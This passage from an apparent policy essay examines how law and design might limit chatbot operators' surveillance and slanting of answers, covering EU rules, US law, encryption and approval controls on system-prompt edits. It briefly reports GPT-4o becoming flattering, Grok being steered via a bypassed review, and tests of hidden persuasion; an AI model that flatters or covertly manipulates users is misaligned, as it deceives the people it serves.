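Anthropic has moved towards keeping more user conversations. Its *Covered Models* explains that, by default, the company stores conversations with its most capable models for at least 30 days, including those in the Claude apps. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The rule applies to models that Anthropic judges to be a substantial step up from earlier ones, which implies that more capable models call for more monitoring of their users.

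OpenAI and Anthropic are now testing similar compromises for businesses. The customer keeps the conversations on its own servers, or OpenAI stores them with encryption keys only the customer holds. The AI company's software scans them for patterns of misuse. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's version sends alerts to the customer, whose employees investigate, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

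This arrangement would be hard to extend to the public. A bank has staff who can investigate an alert about an employee, but a member of the public who is planning an attack can't be left to review the alert about himself. The alert categories matter too, because if an operator added one for "critical of the government", a list of alerts would be surveillance even if nobody read the chats.

People who want an encrypted chatbot have choices. Confer, from the creator of the messaging app Signal, combines sealed hardware with software that anyone can inspect (Goodin, 2026, *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*). Its users hold the encryption keys on their own devices (heise online, *Confer*). The browser company Brave added similar protection in October for one of the models in its assistant, Leo (K, 2026, *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats*). These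 services are much smaller than ChatGPT, whose operator, OpenAI, can still read ordinary chats. OpenAI said in November 2025 that its long-term plans included encryption that would keep out "even OpenAI" (quoted in Privacy Guides, 2025, *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT*).

A model on the user's own computer gives the strongest protection, because the text never leaves the machine. For this reason, Portnoy and Klosowski are less worried about AI features that run entirely on a device (*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, 2026). But the most capable models are too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop, and a local model that searches the web still reveals its searches. A local model also keeps any slant from its training, although nobody can change the model overnight.

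| Option | Example in 2026 | Who can read a chat | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention | ChatGPT's temporary chats | The user, and the operator for up to 30 days | History and memory |
| Private processing | Meta's Incognito Chat | Only the user, if the system works | Images, history and memory |
| Customer-held storage | Anthropic's and OpenAI's new business systems | The customer; the AI company's software scans it | Available only to businesses |
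| Local model | A downloaded model from DeepSeek | Only the user | The most capable models |

### European law on manipulation

None of these options stops an operator from slanting its chatbot's answers, so limits on manipulation depend more on law. The most direct rule is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques since February 2025. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

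A secret instruction to argue against a basic income might well count as deceptive. The other conditions would be much harder to prove. The hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested had barely any measurable effect. A regulator would also have to show significant harm, and the Act's preamble mainly mentions harm to health and finances. The preamble also excludes common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising. A chatbot that pushes a sponsored novel would probably not violate Article 5, though EU consumer law requires companies to disclose paid promotion.

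Article 5 applies regardless of how many users a chatbot has or how capable its model is. It covers techniques that distort behaviour as well as those that aim to, so a regulator need not prove that the operator intended the distortion. But the article's use of the word "purposefully" might help an operator whose chatbot became manipulative by accident, as GPT-4o became flattering.

Other parts of the Act require a company to assess and reduce the risks of its underlying model if that model poses a systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate smaller models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include measures of capability, such as test results, and measures of reach. One measure of reach is the number of registered end users,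 for which the annex sets no threshold. Another is impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always examine, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The chapter describes this risk as a model helping someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act.

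The code focuses mainly on a model's capability and treats reach as a factor that can make the danger worse. That approach suits a criminal who misuses a persuasive model better than an operator that misuses its reach. A company could test its model honestly, find it no more persuasive than rival models, and later add one manipulative sentence to the system prompt for hundreds of millions of people. The company also does most of the testing itself.

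The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, depends more on intent. It requires labels on political advertising and restricts the use of personal data to target it. Its definition includes messages designed to influence an election or a law, even if a company produces them in-house. The regulation might therefore cover an operator that secretly told its chatbot to argue against an AI bill, but investigators would have to find the instruction and establish its purpose.

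### The threshold of 45 million users

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU.

OpenAI must meet the extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to elections, fundamental rights, public security, minors and people's well-being. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) adds that the company must submit to independent audits and publish a register of its advertisements. Fines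 can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

These duties depend only on how many European users a chatbot has. A chatbot with 44 million would escape them even if it were far more persuasive than one with 46 million, which would be covered. A user count is a crude test, but OpenAI can count its users far more easily than anyone can measure how persuasive its model will be in ordinary use.

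The designation may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine call it a hybrid service because many conversations involve no web search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled. If the argument fails, the DSA would clearly cover a slanted choice of sources but might not cover a slanted answer that comes from the model's training.

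Outside auditors stand to gain the most. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks. Others, including some at non-profits, can demand access to whatever is public on ChatGPT's interface, which might stop OpenAI from using its terms of service to block an audit. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could use such data to learn what an interface shows and how a company ranks sources. But the right to public data does not cover private chats, and giving researchers samples of them would create a new privacy risk.

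### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to services of any size. An operator needs a legal basis for using personal data, must state its purpose, and may not keep the data longer than that purpose requires. The law gives extra protection to data about health, religion and political opinions. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that this protection can extend to sensitive facts that someone could infer from other data. An operator that labelled users by how they were likely to vote would therefore usually need their explicit consent, even if they had never mentioned politics.

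On paper, the GDPR strongly limits surveillance, because it covers the labelling itself and not just any harm that follows. Constantin reports that in September 2025 the same court held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data. OpenAI therefore could not justify failing to tell users about its contractors by arguing that the contractors cannot identify the people whose chats they read.

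Enforcement is less certain. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, including €9 million for using data without an adequate legal basis, and OpenAI said it would appeal. Regulators can also punish only the violations they discover, and users cannot see when an operator searches its chat logs internally. Data protection law does little to stop an operator from slanting a chatbot's answers the same way for everyone, since this requires no personal data.

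### The United States

American law places few direct limits on an operator that wants to slant its chatbot's answers. There is no federal equivalent of the GDPR or the DSA. Some states, including California, have privacy laws. California residents can ask a company to show them their data or delete it. The California law applies to businesses that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or that have high enough revenue.

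The US Constitution could also protect the operator. In 2024 the Supreme Court wrote that the First Amendment can protect a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. A chatbot company could argue that its answers deserve the same protection. Courts have not settled the question, but a law requiring political balance would face a constitutional challenge.

An operator is easier to punish when it breaks a promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so OpenAI would take a legal risk if it let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers after promising not to. xAI advertises Grok as politically neutral, which might raise a similar legal question. Because these cases depend on deception, a company can lower its risk by promising less.

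The federal government also has influence as a customer. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Companies can show this partly by disclosing their system prompts. Disclosure would help outsiders, but officials decide what counts as neutral, and a company that wants federal contracts might adjust its chatbot's answers to suit them.

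| Rule | What it mainly depends on | Weakness against an operator |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative technique and harm; intent partly | Effects are hard to prove |
| AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Capability, then reach | They focus on the model |
| EU code of practice | Capability, then reach | Voluntary, with much self-testing |
| EU political advertising rules | Intent or a political client | A secret aim is hard to prove |
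| Digital Services Act | Reach | It may miss chats without a search |
| GDPR | Use of personal data | A uniform slant needs none |
| US consumer law | Deception | A company can promise less |

### Rivals, mixed voices and public chatbots

Structural remedies would reduce an operator's power whether or not it had broken a rule. The mildest is to make switching easy. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires large "gatekeepers" to let people move their data to other services for free. Its list of covered services omits chatbots but includes search engines, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could now plausibly become a gatekeeper if it meets the thresholds.

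Switching to a rival chatbot limits surveillance only if the old operator deletes its copy of the user's chats. Competition also rewards operators for giving users what they like, which is not always honesty. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people prefer flattering chatbots to less agreeable ones and trust them more.

Ghosh and colleagues propose that an interface should show several characters with different views instead of one authoritative voice. Someone asking about rent control might see an economist, a tenant and a landlord disagree. This could make people think harder, though the paper reviews earlier research and does not test the idea on users. The design would do little to restrain the operator, because the same model usually plays every character and the operator could make one of them argue badly.

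Using models from different companies would be a better check. Duck AI, which *Your AI Privacy Toolkit* (Caplan, 2026) recommends for private chats, offers a choice of models in one interface. A service that showed two or three models' answers side by side would expose some slants immediately. But it would cost more to run, and whoever ran it would become a new operator, able to choose the models and perhaps read every question. It also wouldn't help much against a slant that all the companies shared.

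A government could also pay for a public chatbot. Switzerland's federal institutes of technology released a model called Apertus in September 2025, with its training data and methods open to inspection. Outsiders can examine it far more closely than ChatGPT, and auditors could use it as one point of comparison. But it has far fewer users than ChatGPT. If a public chatbot became popular, the state would own it and would need to put it under a body that ministers could not easily replace. Some countries have managed this with public broadcasters, while others have turned theirs into government mouthpieces.

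### Owners and staff

Media law offers a precedent for limiting reach directly. In 2004 the US Congress barred any company's television stations from reaching more than 39% of the country's households. A 39% cap on any chatbot's share of prompts would have affected ChatGPT in June 2026, but not Gemini. It would also have forced some people off a service they had freely chosen, and ChatGPT's share was already falling without a cap.

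Governments can instead decide who may own a service. A 2024 American law made the Chinese company ByteDance give up control of TikTok's business in the United States. Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of President Trump, became one of the main investors in the new company. A law meant to keep a foreign government away from an app's users can therefore leave allies of the users' own government in charge of the app.

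It may be better to separate ownership from control over answers, as some newspapers do by putting editors under an independent trust. OpenAI's history suggests that this is difficult, because a board may be unable to use its legal power to overrule a chief executive. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

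Controls on individual changes are easier to adopt. An operator could require two people to approve every edit to the system prompt, record who asked for it and why, and give an outside auditor a copy of the record. This would probably have stopped a lone employee from making Grok talk about South Africa, provided that nobody could bypass it the way someone bypassed xAI's existing review process. The rule would also need an exception for emergencies, such as OpenAI's late-night edit to limit ChatGPT's flattery.

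Approval rules cannot stop an owner who can dismiss the approvers, but they do increase the number of people who know. With the invented 2% monthly chance that any one person exposes a secret, a plan would last six months as follows:

known to 1 person = 0.98^6 ≈ 89%

known to 10 people = 0.98^60 ≈ 30%

known to 10 people, if legal protection raised the monthly chance to 5% = 0.95^60 ≈ 5%

Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January, protects some employees of companies that build the most advanced models, but mainly when they report catastrophic dangers, such as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A political slant in a chatbot's answers would not normally qualify. An employee in San Francisco who found one might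 have no illegal act to report and have to rely on a journalist instead.
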